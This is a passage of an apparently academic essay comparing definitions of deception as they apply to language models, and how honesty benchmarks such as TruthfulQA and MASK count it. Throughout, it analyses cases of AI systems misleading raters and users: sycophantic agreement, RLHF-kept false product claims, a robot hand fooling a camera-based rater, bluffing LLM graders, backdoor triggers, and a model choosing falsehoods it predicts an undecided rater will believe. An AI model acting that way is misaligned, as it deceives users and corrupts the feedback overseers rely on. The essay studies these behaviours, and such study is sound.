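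Dropping benefit from the definition also avoids the awkward question of what it would mean for a program to gain something. Reward still matters, but only as part of the explanation of why training kept a behaviour, so nobody has to decide whether a high reward is good for the model.

### Deceivers who don't know why it works

Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, applies the same idea to people who mislead others without meaning to. The model is the predatory female *Photuris* firefly, which gives a false mating flash. It is enough that food tends to arrive when she flashes, and she doesn't need to know that the male takes her for a mate. Krstić calls the food the *result* of her behaviour, which explains why she flashes. Misleading the male is the behaviour's *function*, and this makes it deception.

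In Renaissance Venice, women used eye drops made from the belladonna plant to widen their pupils, which people found beautiful. According to Krstić, the drops made the women attractive because pupils also widen during sexual arousal, so they gave a false impression of interest. The women didn't know this, so they intended to look beautiful but not to give a false impression. Krstić concludes that they deceived people without intending to.

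The example is open to doubt because it depends on one explanation of why people like large pupils. It also requires the behaviour to have a function the women did not intend, because they intended only to look beautiful. Krstić answers that a behaviour can acquire its function through cultural or evolutionary adaptation. The practice must then have lasted because of the false impression, which is hard to establish for sixteenth-century cosmetics.

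Whether a behaviour was selected because it misleads is easier to establish for AI training, where developers can keep records and repeat the process under different conditions. The firefly is also a better comparison for a chatbot than a human liar, since the chatbot may lack any understanding of why people like its answers.

### Functions that come from learning

Fireflies acquired their flash through natural selection, which works on organisms that reproduce. Training adjusts a single model, whose habits don't reproduce. Krstić relies on a theory of function that doesn't require reproduction. *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (Garson, 2016) defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its bearer's *differential reproduction* or *differential retention* within a population. Differential retention means outlasting rivals. For example, the brain keeps some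 connections between nerve cells and prunes others, and a connection can acquire a function from whatever made the brain keep it.

Roloff reports in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Garson wants the theory to cover behaviours that animals learn through operant conditioning, meaning reward and punishment. One example is the dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. If its owner opened the door because she believed the dog needed the toilet, the whining persisted because it misled her, and misleading is its function. The dog therefore deceives its owner on this definition every time the whining misleads her, though it deceives nobody on the traditional one.

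### An argument about ratings

Training on ratings also strengthens whatever earns a reward. Combining Garson's theory with Artiga and Paternotte's definition gives an argument about approval-selected misleading:

1. Training kept a misleading pattern of answers because raters scored those answers highly.
2. The raters scored them highly because the answers misled them.
3. The effect that explains why training kept a pattern is the function of that pattern.
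4. Therefore, the function of the pattern is to mislead.

If the pattern then misleads a user, it meets both of Artiga and Paternotte's conditions, and the system has deceived that user. The argument doesn't depend on what the system believes or wants, but each of its premises is false in some cases.

Premise 1 fails when the false claims are a by-product, as the heart's noise is a by-product of pumping blood. If El and Zou's model won votes because its style was livelier, and the inflated death toll in its post about a bombing was only a side effect of that style, then the error has no function.

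Ratings can give false claims a new function even if the model could already make them before anyone rated it. Artiga and Paternotte accept that an old trait can gain a new function, as feathers did when they first kept animals warm and later served for flight. Pretraining gave the shop chatbot the ability to claim that a television had a feature it lacked. Training on ratings then made such claims far more common, and the ratings only have to explain this increase.

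### Pleasing raters and misleading them

Premise 2 is false if raters enjoy flattery without believing it. Often raters will partly believe the flattery and partly just enjoy it, and then we have to ask how much of the pattern's success depended on false beliefs.

Suppose a model comments on a bad business plan. Before training on ratings, 30% of its answers are flattering and 70% are honest. Raters score flattery 0.8 and honesty 0.4. With β at 0.1, the formula for the effect of ratings puts flattery at about 96% after training. Now suppose the raters read an accountant's report on the plan before they score. They no longer believe the flattery, but they still like its tone and score it 0.6. Flattery would then reach about 76%, so 46 points of the original 66-point rise would have happened without misleading anyone.

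In this example, misleading the raters helped the flattery spread, so it is reasonable to call that one function of the flattery, along with pleasing them. A trait can have two functions, as feathers both keep birds warm and help them fly. But if the informed raters had also scored flattery at 0.8, the other raters' false beliefs would have made no difference, and the flattery's only function would have been to please.

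Showing raters the facts before they score therefore tests premise 2 directly. The premise held for both the robot hand and the shop chatbot, whose tricks no longer raised their scores once the raters knew the facts. OpenAI has published no such test of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Most training puts a reward model between the raters and the chatbot, but the raters' false beliefs can still be part of the explanation for what the chatbot does. If invented evidence misled the raters into preferring answers that contained it, the reward model learned to score invented evidence highly, and the chatbot learned to invent it. The Pong program's endless rallies are different, because nobody's false belief led training to favour them.

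The argument also does not apply to the programming task that Wen and colleagues studied. The reward there came from simple tests, so whatever behaviour training strengthened has the function of passing those tests. The programs misled the evaluators as a side effect.

### Which pattern did training keep?

Premise 3 requires a description of the pattern, and the verdict can depend on which description is used. The pattern "agree with the user when the user is wrong" seems able to succeed only by misleading people. But training may have kept the simpler pattern "agree with the user", which also earns good ratings when the user is right.

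Suppose users are right in 80% of training conversations, and raters tend to share the users' mistakes. The table gives the average scores for three patterns.

| Pattern | Score when user is right | Score when user is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| Agree only when the user is right | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Always disagree | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

Always agreeing beats always disagreeing by 0.60, including 0.56 from conversations where the user was right. It beats the selective pattern by only 0.04, but all of that comes from conversations where the user was wrong.

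The function of agreeing depends on which alternatives the model had. If the model couldn't tell when users were wrong, it couldn't have learned to agree only when they were right. Training then selected agreement mainly because users are usually right, just as honest alarm calls exist because they usually report real predators. The misleading answers are errors in this case. If the model could tell, it could have learned to agree selectively, and training selected constant agreement only because it misled raters.

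The shop chatbot could tell when a product lacked a feature, since it mostly reported missing features correctly before training on ratings. But rewarding "yes, it has that" when the feature is present might make the chatbot say yes more often in general, including when the feature is absent. Researchers could measure this by training a chatbot only on conversations about features that the products have. If its false claims rose just as much, the fact that such claims mislead customers would not explain the increase.

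Krstić holds that functions are *proximal*, meaning that a thing's function is its first relevant effect in the causal chain. On this view, the heart's function is, strictly speaking, to beat, and the circulation of the blood is a result. The rater's false belief likewise comes before the high score, so misleading is the pattern's function and not just a means to high scores.

### Do answers compete?

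On Garson's theory, a trait has a function only if it wins out within a population. *Functions and Populations* (2024) describes a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing, and revises this condition in response to critics who find it arbitrary or unfit for purpose. Some such condition seems necessary. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks the function of their hardness is to resist the waves. The rocks don't compete, because when a soft rock crumbles, its neighbours are no more likely to survive.

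A model's possible answers to a prompt compete because each persists only by having a probability, and those probabilities add up to one, so if one rises, others must fall. The shares of hard and soft rocks on the beach also add up to one, but the rocks don't compete, because a rock's chance of surviving doesn't depend on those shares. In the original supplement example, the truth scored 0.4 and the myth ended at 96%. If the truth had scored 0.9, the myth would have ended at about 14%, even with its own score unchanged. Many training methods score answers the model has just generated, so when a rival makes an answer less probable, that answer also has fewer chances to be rewarded.

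A sceptic can object that these are tendencies of one model, not individuals. But the same is true of a dog's tendencies to whine, bark and scratch at the door, so anyone who accepts that conditioning creates functions has little reason to deny that training on ratings does too. Someone who thinks only things that reproduce can have functions should reject premise 3 for both the dog and the chatbot.

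Even if a tool's function comes from its makers, a chatbot whose overall function is to help customers can have a habit whose function is to mislead them. The developers' intention to make it helpful explains why the company built the chatbot and trained it on ratings, but not why the training strengthened false claims about televisions, which perhaps nobody at the company wanted or knew about.

### Misled raters and misled users

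The benefit-based definition is hard to apply to finished chatbots because their users no longer affect any reward. The selected-function definition avoids this problem because a behaviour's function depends on how that behaviour was selected in the past.

Krstić argues that deception doesn't need a particular target. Some snakes play dead, which deters predators, and the act may also fool an animal that was never going to attack. That is still deception, because the function of playing dead is to mislead. Likewise, a habit that training kept because it misled raters deceives any user who falls for it. A different setting can change the function, as when someone plays dead on a stage, but a chatbot in a shop is doing what it did in training, in much the same kind of conversation.

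Suppose instead that raters knew an answer was wrong but rewarded its supportive tone, and that a user later believes it. The answer has misled the user, perhaps as badly as the shop's customers were misled, but it isn't deception on this definition because its function was to please.

### Copying and mimicry

For copied falsehoods, the argument stops at the first premise. Pretraining strengthened the answer that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck because those words matched the training text. The answer would have survived equally well if no reader had ever believed it. Misleading people is to a copied myth what the thumping noise is to the heart. (Text that someone wrote in order to deceive is a more complicated case.)

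A copied myth is less clearly a *mistake*, which Krstić describes as a departure from the purpose something is designed to achieve. Pretraining rewards matching human text, and the myth matches it. The answer is a mistake only if judged against the accurate information that developers and users want from the finished system, and it is not deception either way.

Language models can be compared to animals that deceive by imitation, since both involve copying. In *Deception as Mimicry* (2023), Artiga and Paternotte argue that all deception is a kind of mimicry. On their account, a trait mimics something if its function is to cause the same representation in a receiver as that thing would, by being a partial copy of it. The mimicry is deceptive if its function is to cause that representation when it is false. For example, a stick insect's twig-like appearance has the function of making a predator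 represent a twig where there is an insect.

Some mimicry is honest on this account. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste bad, so a bird that has tried one learns to avoid both. The resemblance stops the bird from telling the two species apart, but its function isn't to make the bird represent anything falsely.

The stick insect's resemblance to a twig persisted because it misled predators. Pretraining preserves a model's resemblance to human text whether or not that resemblance misleads anyone. A model that reproduces human falsehoods is therefore more like a photocopier reproducing a misprinted timetable than like a stick insect.

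Training on ratings can also produce a resemblance that is selected because it misleads. In the reading task, the model's invented evidence became more convincing after RLHF, so its wrong answers looked more like right ones. If training favoured these answers because the raters behind the reward model had mistaken such answers for right ones, they are deceptive mimics. The robot hand fits the definition especially well. Artiga and Paternotte stress that a mimic only has to resemble what it imitates from the observer's point of view, and from one camera angle the hand appeared to be grasping the object.

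### What counts as misinformation

Artiga and Paternotte's original definition did not specify what "misinformation" means, and Birch argues that this is a problem. If misinformation means a false belief, the definition excludes animals too simple to have beliefs. If a signal misinforms whenever it makes anything false more probable, as Skyrms holds, the definition includes signals that are merely vague.

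Suppose a monkey species has one alarm call for both leopards and eagles. At any moment there is a 10% chance of a leopard, a 10% chance of an eagle and an 80% chance of neither. After a call, the chance of each predator is 50%. If the predator is a leopard, the call has raised the probability of an eagle from 10% to 50%, which makes it misinformation in Skyrms's sense. The call's function is also to produce this state of alertness. It would therefore count as deceptive, although the caller is doing its best with the only signal it has.

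Fallis and Lewis (2021), in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, discuss a related puzzle about mimicry. A male firefly that sees the *Photuris* flash learns something true, that it comes from either a mate or a mimic. If the flash raises the probability of a mimic from 2% to 20%, he has moved closer to the truth in one respect, since the flash does come from a mimic, which then eats him. Fallis and Lewis propose a new account of what signals mean to explain how the flash misleads him.

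Artiga and Paternotte reply to these objections by replacing "misinformation" with "a false representation". The firefly represents a mate when there isn't one, so the flash misleads him. The monkeys' call only leaves open which predator is near, so it doesn't mislead. They use "representation" broadly, for any state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate, so an insect can have one without having concepts. The reply works if the firefly's state means "mate" and not "mate or mimic". They leave it to other theories to explain why it means "mate".

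Human raters can be deceived because they have ordinary beliefs about whether an answer is correct. But in the shop chatbot's case, a language model acted as the customer and gave the ratings used in training. Whether a chatbot can deceive such a rater depends on whether the rater represents the product as having the feature or only reacts to certain words.

Birch's own definition avoids false representations and the word "function". A signal is deceptive if:

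1. it gets the receiver to do something;
2. the receiver responds that way because the response pays off in some other situation, which the signal makes more probable from the receiver's standpoint;
3. the sender uses the signal as part of a strategy, meaning a repeatable pattern and not a one-off;
4. selection maintained the strategy at least partly because of the pay-offs from the receiver's response in the actual situation.

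The alarm call isn't deceptive on this definition, because taking cover is useful whether the predator is a leopard or an eagle. The shop chatbot's claim is plausibly deceptive. Customers reward "it has 8K" because buying the television makes sense when the claim is true, and training strengthened false claims because customers responded to them in the same way. Copied myths fail the fourth condition, since no reader's response helped to maintain them. Flattery that raters see through fails the second, because their approval doesn't depend on mistaking the situation for a different one. Birch disagrees with Artiga and Paternotte about what being misled involves, but their definitions classify these cases in the same way.

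### Identical models with different histories

Suppose that two companies end up with models that have identical parameters, which is extremely unlikely but possible in principle. The first company's model learned to overpraise supplements because its raters believed the praise. The second company never used ratings, and its model picked up the same habit from advertisements in its training text. Both models give the same answers to the same customers and do the same harm, but under the selected-function definition only the first model deceives anyone.

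Artiga and Paternotte accept this kind of consequence. They imagine a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse a signal. They call this a collective error rather than deception, even if the mutants benefit, because the misuse didn't spread as a result of its effect on others. Counterfeiting is a familiar parallel. A banknote from the mint and a perfect forgery can be physically identical, and only their histories make one of them counterfeit.

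Still, people care about forgery because of what forgers will do next, and two identical models with different histories will respond identically to every future question and to any further training. A customer who wants protection from false claims therefore has no reason to prefer one to the other.

The history does matter to the companies, because they can use it to avoid building another model with the same fault. The first company needs raters who can check the claims, and cleaning up its training text may achieve little. The second company needs to clean up its text, since it doesn't use ratings that better raters could improve. An outside tester who has only the finished model can't tell which company built it, and so can't tell whether it is deceptive in this sense.

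## Cases where copying and selection are mixed

One of the two identical models learned its habit from raters and the other from advertisements, but most finished chatbots have learned from both text and scores. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats the two as complementary explanations of why models state falsehoods. People may also have written the text to mislead, as they do with some advertisements.

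### A copied lie

A seller of an anxiety supplement tries out dozens of advertisements and keeps the one that brings in the most money. This advertisement claims that the supplement cured nine in ten patients in a hospital trial, but there was no trial. The seller posts it on hundreds of websites, and other sellers copy it. A model learns the claim from these pages and repeats it to a user who asks about anxiety.

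The seller wrote the advertisement to mislead and kept it because it did, so misleading is its function. The model's answer might inherit that function. A newborn's heart has the function of pumping blood because it is a copy of hearts that natural selection favoured for pumping. The model's sentence is likewise a copy of sentences that sellers kept because they fooled people. If nobody had fallen for the advertisement, it would be on far fewer pages, and the model would rarely repeat it.

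On the other side, pretraining would have taught the model the same words regardless of why they were common. The model would have learned the advertisement just as well if the same number of copies had spread as a joke. Shkolnikov's thought experiment supports this side. A program tosses one coin to decide whether to write that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to write that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the result looks like a plan to deceive. Weighting the coins can make that result more common without making the program deceitful. Training on fraudulent advertisements similarly weights the coins.

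Shkolnikov compares a model to a person reading out a misleading script, and warns against concluding that the model invented a deceptive strategy when it may have reproduced or recombined patterns from its training text.

The comparison shows who devised the strategy, but not whether the person reading the script is deceiving anyone. A receptionist who knows the script is false and reads it to convince patients is deceiving them, even though someone else wrote it, while one who trusts the script is not. A model that merely copies the advertisement is closer to the trusting receptionist, because pretraining gives it no aim of convincing anybody.

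We can't determine a text's function just from how it spread. The claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis is an honest mistake, but it also spread because people believed and repeated it. If that were enough to give it the function of misleading, every popular misconception would be deceptive, and the definition would fail the error condition. The knuckle claim differs from the seller's because most people who passed it on meant to inform, while the seller meant to mislead.

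The best verdict is that the advertisement's text keeps its function, but the model's habit of repeating it doesn't acquire one. Artiga and Paternotte apply their definition to states, including remarks, so the advertisement can still be deceptive when a chatbot repeats it, in which case the seller has deceived the user through the model.

The verdict changes if the seller floods the web with the claim to make chatbots repeat it. The model's habit then exists because someone wanted it to mislead users. That intention would give the habit the function of misleading, just as a maker's intention gives a tool its function.

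### A myth that raters strengthened

In the original supplement example, training on text gives the myth a probability of 30%, and training on scores from raters who believe it raises this to 96%. Selection therefore seems responsible for most of the model's misleading answers, though not necessarily because they mislead. If the raters already believed the myth, they gave the answers high scores for matching what they thought, so training selected the myth for agreeing with people rather than for misleading them. A developer could check this by asking raters for their opinion before showing them any answers.

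The benefit-based definition ignores this difference. The conditions Kenton and colleagues use are met wherever the rater's belief came from, because a high score would be appropriate if the supplement worked, and it doesn't. This looks like a fault in the definition, because two people who share a mistake and praise each other for it aren't deceiving each other.

Now suppose the raters were undecided until the answers persuaded them. The table shows how the result depends on the training text. As before, persuaded raters score the myth 0.8 and the truth 0.4, raters who have read the clinical trials score them 0.2 and 0.9, and β is 0.1.

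| Myth after pretraining | After scores from persuaded raters | After scores from informed raters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | less than 0.01% |
| 30% | 96% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 0.8% |

In the bottom row, the ratings matter as well as copying in explaining why the model repeats the myth. The persuaded raters add only about 10 percentage points compared with raters who score both answers alike, but they add 99 points compared with informed raters, who would have almost eliminated the myth.

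The comparison with informed raters is the better test of function because it shows what would have happened if the answers had not misled anyone. This test doesn't require any particular share of the habit to come from selection. The verdict changes if the myth would not have survived had the raters known it was false, even if the training text had already made it common.

Artiga and Paternotte's view of functions supports the same conclusion. They favour the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory, on which a trait's function is whatever explains why it has persisted recently. They concede that there is no principled way to say how recent the history must be, but the ratings are more recent than pretraining. The percentages still matter to a developer choosing between cleaning up the text and finding better raters. In the bottom row, cleaning up the text would not be enough,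 because persuaded raters can raise a myth from 5% to 74%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that later training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Myths that raters strengthen may therefore be the exception. They are most likely on subjects where the raters know no more than the people who wrote the training text.

### Imitating approved answers

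Developers can also use ratings without giving the model a reward. In *rejection sampling*, the model writes many answers, raters or a reward model pick the good ones, and the model learns to imitate those by predicting the next token, as it did in pretraining.

Suppose a model states the myth in 300 of 1,000 answers and the truth in the other 700. Raters approve 80% of the myths and 40% of the true answers, which leaves 240 myths and 280 true answers for the model to imitate. The myth's share has risen from 30% to 46%. If the developer repeats the process twice more with the same approval rates, it rises to 63% and then 77%.

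In each round of training, the model only copies answers, but raters choose which ones. This is even more like natural selection than ordinary RLHF is, because copying passes on the approved answers, as inheritance passes on traits in animals, and the rejected answers are dropped. If raters approved the myth because it convinced them, its function is to mislead.

*Distillation* is a harder case. A company trains a new model to imitate the shop chatbot, which learned from ratings to claim features that products lack. No rater scores the new model. If the new model still inherits the chatbot's function of misleading, it may seem inconsistent to deny that a pretrained model inherits the same function from a fraudulent advertisement in its training data.

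The pretrained model copied a sentence from an advertisement and used it to answer a question, whereas the distilled model copies the earlier chatbot's habit of telling customers that a product has whatever they want, and uses it for the same purpose the chatbot did. The distilled model resembles a young *Photuris* firefly that has never caught anything. The firefly's flash has the function of misleading because males were fooled by its ancestors' flashes, and the model's habit likewise exists because raters were fooled by the earlier chatbot's claims.

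This distinction isn't sharp. A model that has read thousands of fraudulent advertisements may have learned all the sellers' methods, including how to invent trials and set false deadlines. The more of these methods it reproduces, the stronger the case that it has copied a habit, but the theory of functions provides no cutoff.

The benefit-based definition is also hard to apply here. A rater's false belief can get an answer into the training set, but the loss depends only on how well the model predicts that answer. Whether this is deception depends on whether being chosen as an example counts as a benefit. The distilled model doesn't get even this possible benefit, because nobody chose among its own answers.

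### Guessing when "I don't know" earns nothing

A model can also state a falsehood that nobody has written. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that pretraining leads to factual errors, such as wrong birthdays, even if the training text contains no mistakes. A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts, so it has to have learned it from the text. In the paper's simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

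Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

The scores also influence which methods and models developers keep. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had GPT-5 answer 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold its answer when the two answers were inconsistent. Its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes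 the more cautious claim that evaluations don't directly cause the false answers, but most encourage guessing.

Rewarding correct answers selects for guessing, because some guesses are right. But wrong guesses earn nothing, and a grader with a reliable answer key isn't misled by them. Under the function-based definition, the wrong guesses are errors rather than deception, like the false alarms of a monkey that calls at every shadow. The benefit-based definition gives the same result, since the system earned no points by causing a false belief.

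Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who guess in multiple-choice exams and bluff in written ones. This difference matters for the definitions of deception, because a guess can earn a mark only by being right, whereas a bluff can also earn one by fooling the examiner.

The same can happen with language models. In four of the ten tests, the grader is another language model, which Kalai and colleagues warn may mark a wrong bluff as correct. If a grader accepts one wrong answer in ten, a model with a 20% chance of being right earns an average of 0.20 points per question from right answers and 0.08 from wrong ones, so about 29% of its score comes from misleading the grader. With the same grader, a model that guesses a birthday at random is right on average once in 365 attempts, so about 97% of its score comes from misleading the grader.

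*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can score better by making something up than by admitting ignorance. If the raters can't check the answer and take its confident tone as a sign of knowledge, training keeps that tone because it misleads them.

Whether confident guessing counts as deception therefore depends on how the guesses earned their points. A model that guesses a date doesn't believe its answer, so it meets the weaker disbelief condition that Carson discusses. But the intent-based definition depends on what the model was trying to do, and the model may be trying to get the date right rather than to be believed.

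### A falsehood that the model came to believe

Training on ratings might change what a model represents as true as well as what it outputs. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility for models that learn to give a wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. Such a model may still represent the answer as false, or training may have led it to represent the answer as true when the trigger is present.

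A model that learned to praise the supplement might likewise come to believe that the supplement works. If the model later managed a clinic's budget and ordered the supplement for anxious patients, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so, that would be some evidence that it believes the claim, in whatever sense it believes anything.

On the traditional definition, the model isn't deceiving its users, because it tells them what it takes to be true, wherever that belief came from. On Kenton and colleagues' conditions, it was deceiving its raters during training, because their misplaced approval increased its reward and the conditions don't depend on what the model believed. Chen and colleagues would disagree, because they require the receiver's belief to conflict with the sender's.

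Under the function-based definition, it is unclear whether these cases are deception. If training produced the belief because it led to answers that misled raters, the belief's function is to mislead. But if the model intends to inform the user, Artiga and Paternotte would have to treat the model like Mary, whose act got its function from her intention to tell John the day.

A human parallel would be a company that sells a worthless product and promotes only the salespeople who believe in it, because they sell more. The salespeople are sincere, but the company's system works by misleading customers, so it is reasonable to say that the company deceives people and its salespeople don't. The same applies to the model if it can intend to inform someone. If it can't, it has no intention that could override the function it got from training, and its answers are deceptive. Whether the model's answers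 are deceptive therefore depends on whether it has intentions, a question the function-based definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Predicting what a rater will believe

Suppose a model can tell who will score its answer. When a nurse who has read the clinical trials asks about a supplement, the model says the evidence is poor. When someone unfamiliar with the trials asks, it says the supplement works, because it predicts that this person will believe it and give a high score. Pretraining may have taught the model to predict what people believe, and training on ratings then rewarded it for using those predictions.

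Shi and colleagues use the term *strategic sycophancy* for agreement that a model selects because it represents agreement as leading to good ratings. Even strategic sycophancy needn't be deception on the traditional definition, because a model can predict a rating without predicting any change in the rater's beliefs.

If the rater is already certain that the supplement works, the model correctly predicts that the truth would annoy the rater, but it only has to agree and doesn't need to cause a false belief. An undecided rater, however, will give the myth a high score only after coming to believe it. A model that chooses the myth for that reason is trying to cause the belief to get the score. If it succeeds and doesn't take the myth to be true, it meets the traditional definition of deception.

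An answer intended to mislead a rater also meets the other definitions of deception. The rater's belief ends up further from what the evidence supports, and the rater's mistake raises the model's reward. The intention also gives the answer the function of misleading, so the model can deceive someone on its first attempt, before training has rewarded the behaviour.

It doesn't matter that the model learned its methods from human text, since a con man who learned his trade from books is still a con man. Unlike the person with the script, this model chooses what to say by predicting what the listener will believe.

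### The definitions compared

Every case in the table counts as deceptive on the effect-based definition, assuming the user believes the false claim and would reject it after studying all the evidence. The benefit column uses Kenton and colleagues' main measure, which is lower loss or higher reward during training.

| Case | Intent-based | Effect-based | Benefit-based | Function-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
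| Copied myth | No: the reader's belief plays no part in the answer | Yes: the user believes it | No: the reader's response doesn't affect the loss | No: the model says it because it was common in the text |
| Answer that training kept because it misled raters | Depends: did the model choose it to produce a false belief? | Yes: the user believes it | Yes: the raters' mistake raised the reward | Yes: training kept it because it misled |
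| Copied fraudulent advertisement | No: only the seller meant to mislead | Yes: the user believes it | No: any sale benefits the seller, not the model | Depends: yes for the text, no for the model's habit |
| Copied myth that raters strengthened | Depends: did the model choose it to produce a false belief? | Yes: the user believes it | Yes: raters rewarded it because they thought it was true | Depends: did the answers persuade the raters or only agree with them? |
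| Imitation of answers that misled raters | Depends: did the model learn to aim at people's beliefs or only to repeat the answers? | Yes: the user believes it | Depends: is being chosen as a training example a benefit? | Yes: the raters' mistake determined what the model copied |
| Confident guessing | Depends: is the model trying to be right or to be believed? | Yes: the user takes the guess for a fact | Depends: did graders accept wrong answers as right? | Depends: did misleading graders help to keep the habit? |
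| Rewarded falsehood that the model believes | No: the model takes it to be true | Yes: the user believes it | Yes: the raters' mistake raised the reward | Depends: can the model intend to inform? |
| Answer chosen because an undecided rater will believe it | Yes: the false belief is the means to a high score | Yes: the rater and the user believe it | Yes: the rater's mistake raises the reward | Yes: the model's intention gives the answer its function |

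## What honesty tests count as deception

To apply most of these definitions, a tester has to know how training shaped a model or what the model was trying to do. People who design honesty tests rarely know either, so they count something they can observe, such as false statements or contradictions. What they choose to count can greatly change the result.

Suppose a company puts 1,000 questions to a chatbot that is still learning from its users' ratings, and 100 of the answers give the user a false belief or strengthen one. With complete records, the company could sort those 100 answers by cause:

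- Copied myths (50): the chatbot repeats a myth from its training text, and gives the same answer to a neutral question.
- Agreement (20): the chatbot goes along with a mistake the user had already made. Training kept this habit because users liked answers that matched their own views.
- Fooled raters (25): the chatbot has a habit that training kept because it misled raters, such as claiming that a product has whatever the customer wants. Ten of these answers are literally true but misleading.
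- Chosen to be believed (5): the chatbot makes a false claim because it predicts that the user will believe it and give a high rating.

Outside the first group, the chatbot gives the right answer when someone asks a neutral question. The table shows how many answers are deceptive depending on what the company counts as deception.

| What the company counts | Copied myths | Agreement | Fooled raters | Chosen to be believed | Total |
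|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading answers (effect-based) | 50 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 100 |
| False statements | 50 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 90 |
| Answers rewarded because the user believed something false (benefit-based) | 0 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 50 |
| False statements that contradict the chatbot's neutral answer | 0 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| Answers whose function is to mislead (function-based) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
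| Answers meant to mislead (intent-based) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The company could report a deception rate of anything from 0.5% to 10% without getting a single fact wrong.

### Counting false statements

TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, counts false statements. In the example, a test like it would count all 50 copied myths but none of the ten answers that mislead with literally true statements.

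Lin and colleagues presented TruthfulQA as a test of truthfulness, but developers have often treated such tests as measures of honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, object that these tests mostly measure accuracy. They cite a 2023 document in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defined its honesty evaluations as tests of whether models give accurate and factual information. A model can do better on such a test by learning more facts, without becoming less willing to say things it believes are false. Ren and colleagues also point out that larger models now score better on TruthfulQA, a reversal of the early trend.

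Shi and colleagues coded 50 benchmarks by what they test. All of them test fabrication, which means actively producing false content. Only 18% test omission. Only three benchmarks touch on *pragmatic distortion*, which means misleading with technically true statements and includes paltering, and none of the three makes it the main focus. Of the 50 benchmarks, 76% look at misleading users, 16% at misleading evaluators, and 6% at misleading developers or the training process.

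This matters for models trained on ratings, because the shop chatbot learned to mislead with true statements as well as false ones. Shi and colleagues explain why tests for this are rare. A designer has to specify what the model should have said to test for omission, and judge what a reader would infer to test for pragmatic distortion. They suggest adding two versions to any factual benchmark, one that checks whether the model reports all the relevant facts and one that checks whether it frames them fairly.

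### Comparing statements with beliefs

Ren and colleagues built MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) to measure lying separately from accuracy. They adopt the traditional definition of lying, including its condition of intent. The test has three steps:

1. A *pressure prompt* puts the model in a situation where honesty conflicts with another aim, such as writing a press statement that the truth would spoil.
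2. The testers ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. If the fact is a matter of yes or no, they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model works out what each response says about the fact, and a program compares the results.

If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model has no belief on the matter and can't be lying about it. Evasive answers don't count as lies either.

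Ren and colleagues keep 500 of the full set's 1,500 examples private to check whether models have merely adapted to the public ones. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure. They include prompts for the model to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood, invent statistics or stand by something false it said earlier.

A model that has learned the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis will probably repeat it both under pressure and in reply to neutral questions. MASK would count that model as inaccurate but honest, because its answers under pressure match what it says otherwise. TruthfulQA would mark the same answer as a failure.

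Among ten leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63.0%. GPT-4o lied on 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). This suggests that knowing more does not by itself make a model more honest.

The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that always dodged the question would get 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model in the comparison gave a plainly honest answer in more than 46% of cases.

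Newer models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's April 2026 system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The card lists MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Anthropic calculates the rate as Ren and colleagues do, some of the improvement could come from evasive answers. Mythos Preview's honesty rate was only 80.0% on another test in the card, which measures whether a model rejects false premises. A model that sincerely shares the user's mistake would fail that test but could still pass MASK.

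MASK tests whether a model disbelieves what it says, but not whether it intends to mislead. Ren and colleagues wrote that intent into the scenarios and did not check whether the model had it. A model that abandons its neutral answer out of habit therefore counts as lying, even if it isn't trying to make anyone believe anything. MASK also leaves out omissions and misleading truths by design, so it would count 40 of the 100 answers in the example as deceptive, though only five of those 40 meet the traditional definition.

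### Measuring what the listener comes to believe

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measure deception by its effect on a listener. In their experiments, one language model tried to get a buyer to view a house, gave nutrition advice, raised money for charity or bargained over a set of items. A second model played a trusting listener, and the researchers used a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation. Their measure is *belief misalignment*:

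R = ( ‖φ − b_end‖₁ − ‖φ − b_start‖₁ ) / n

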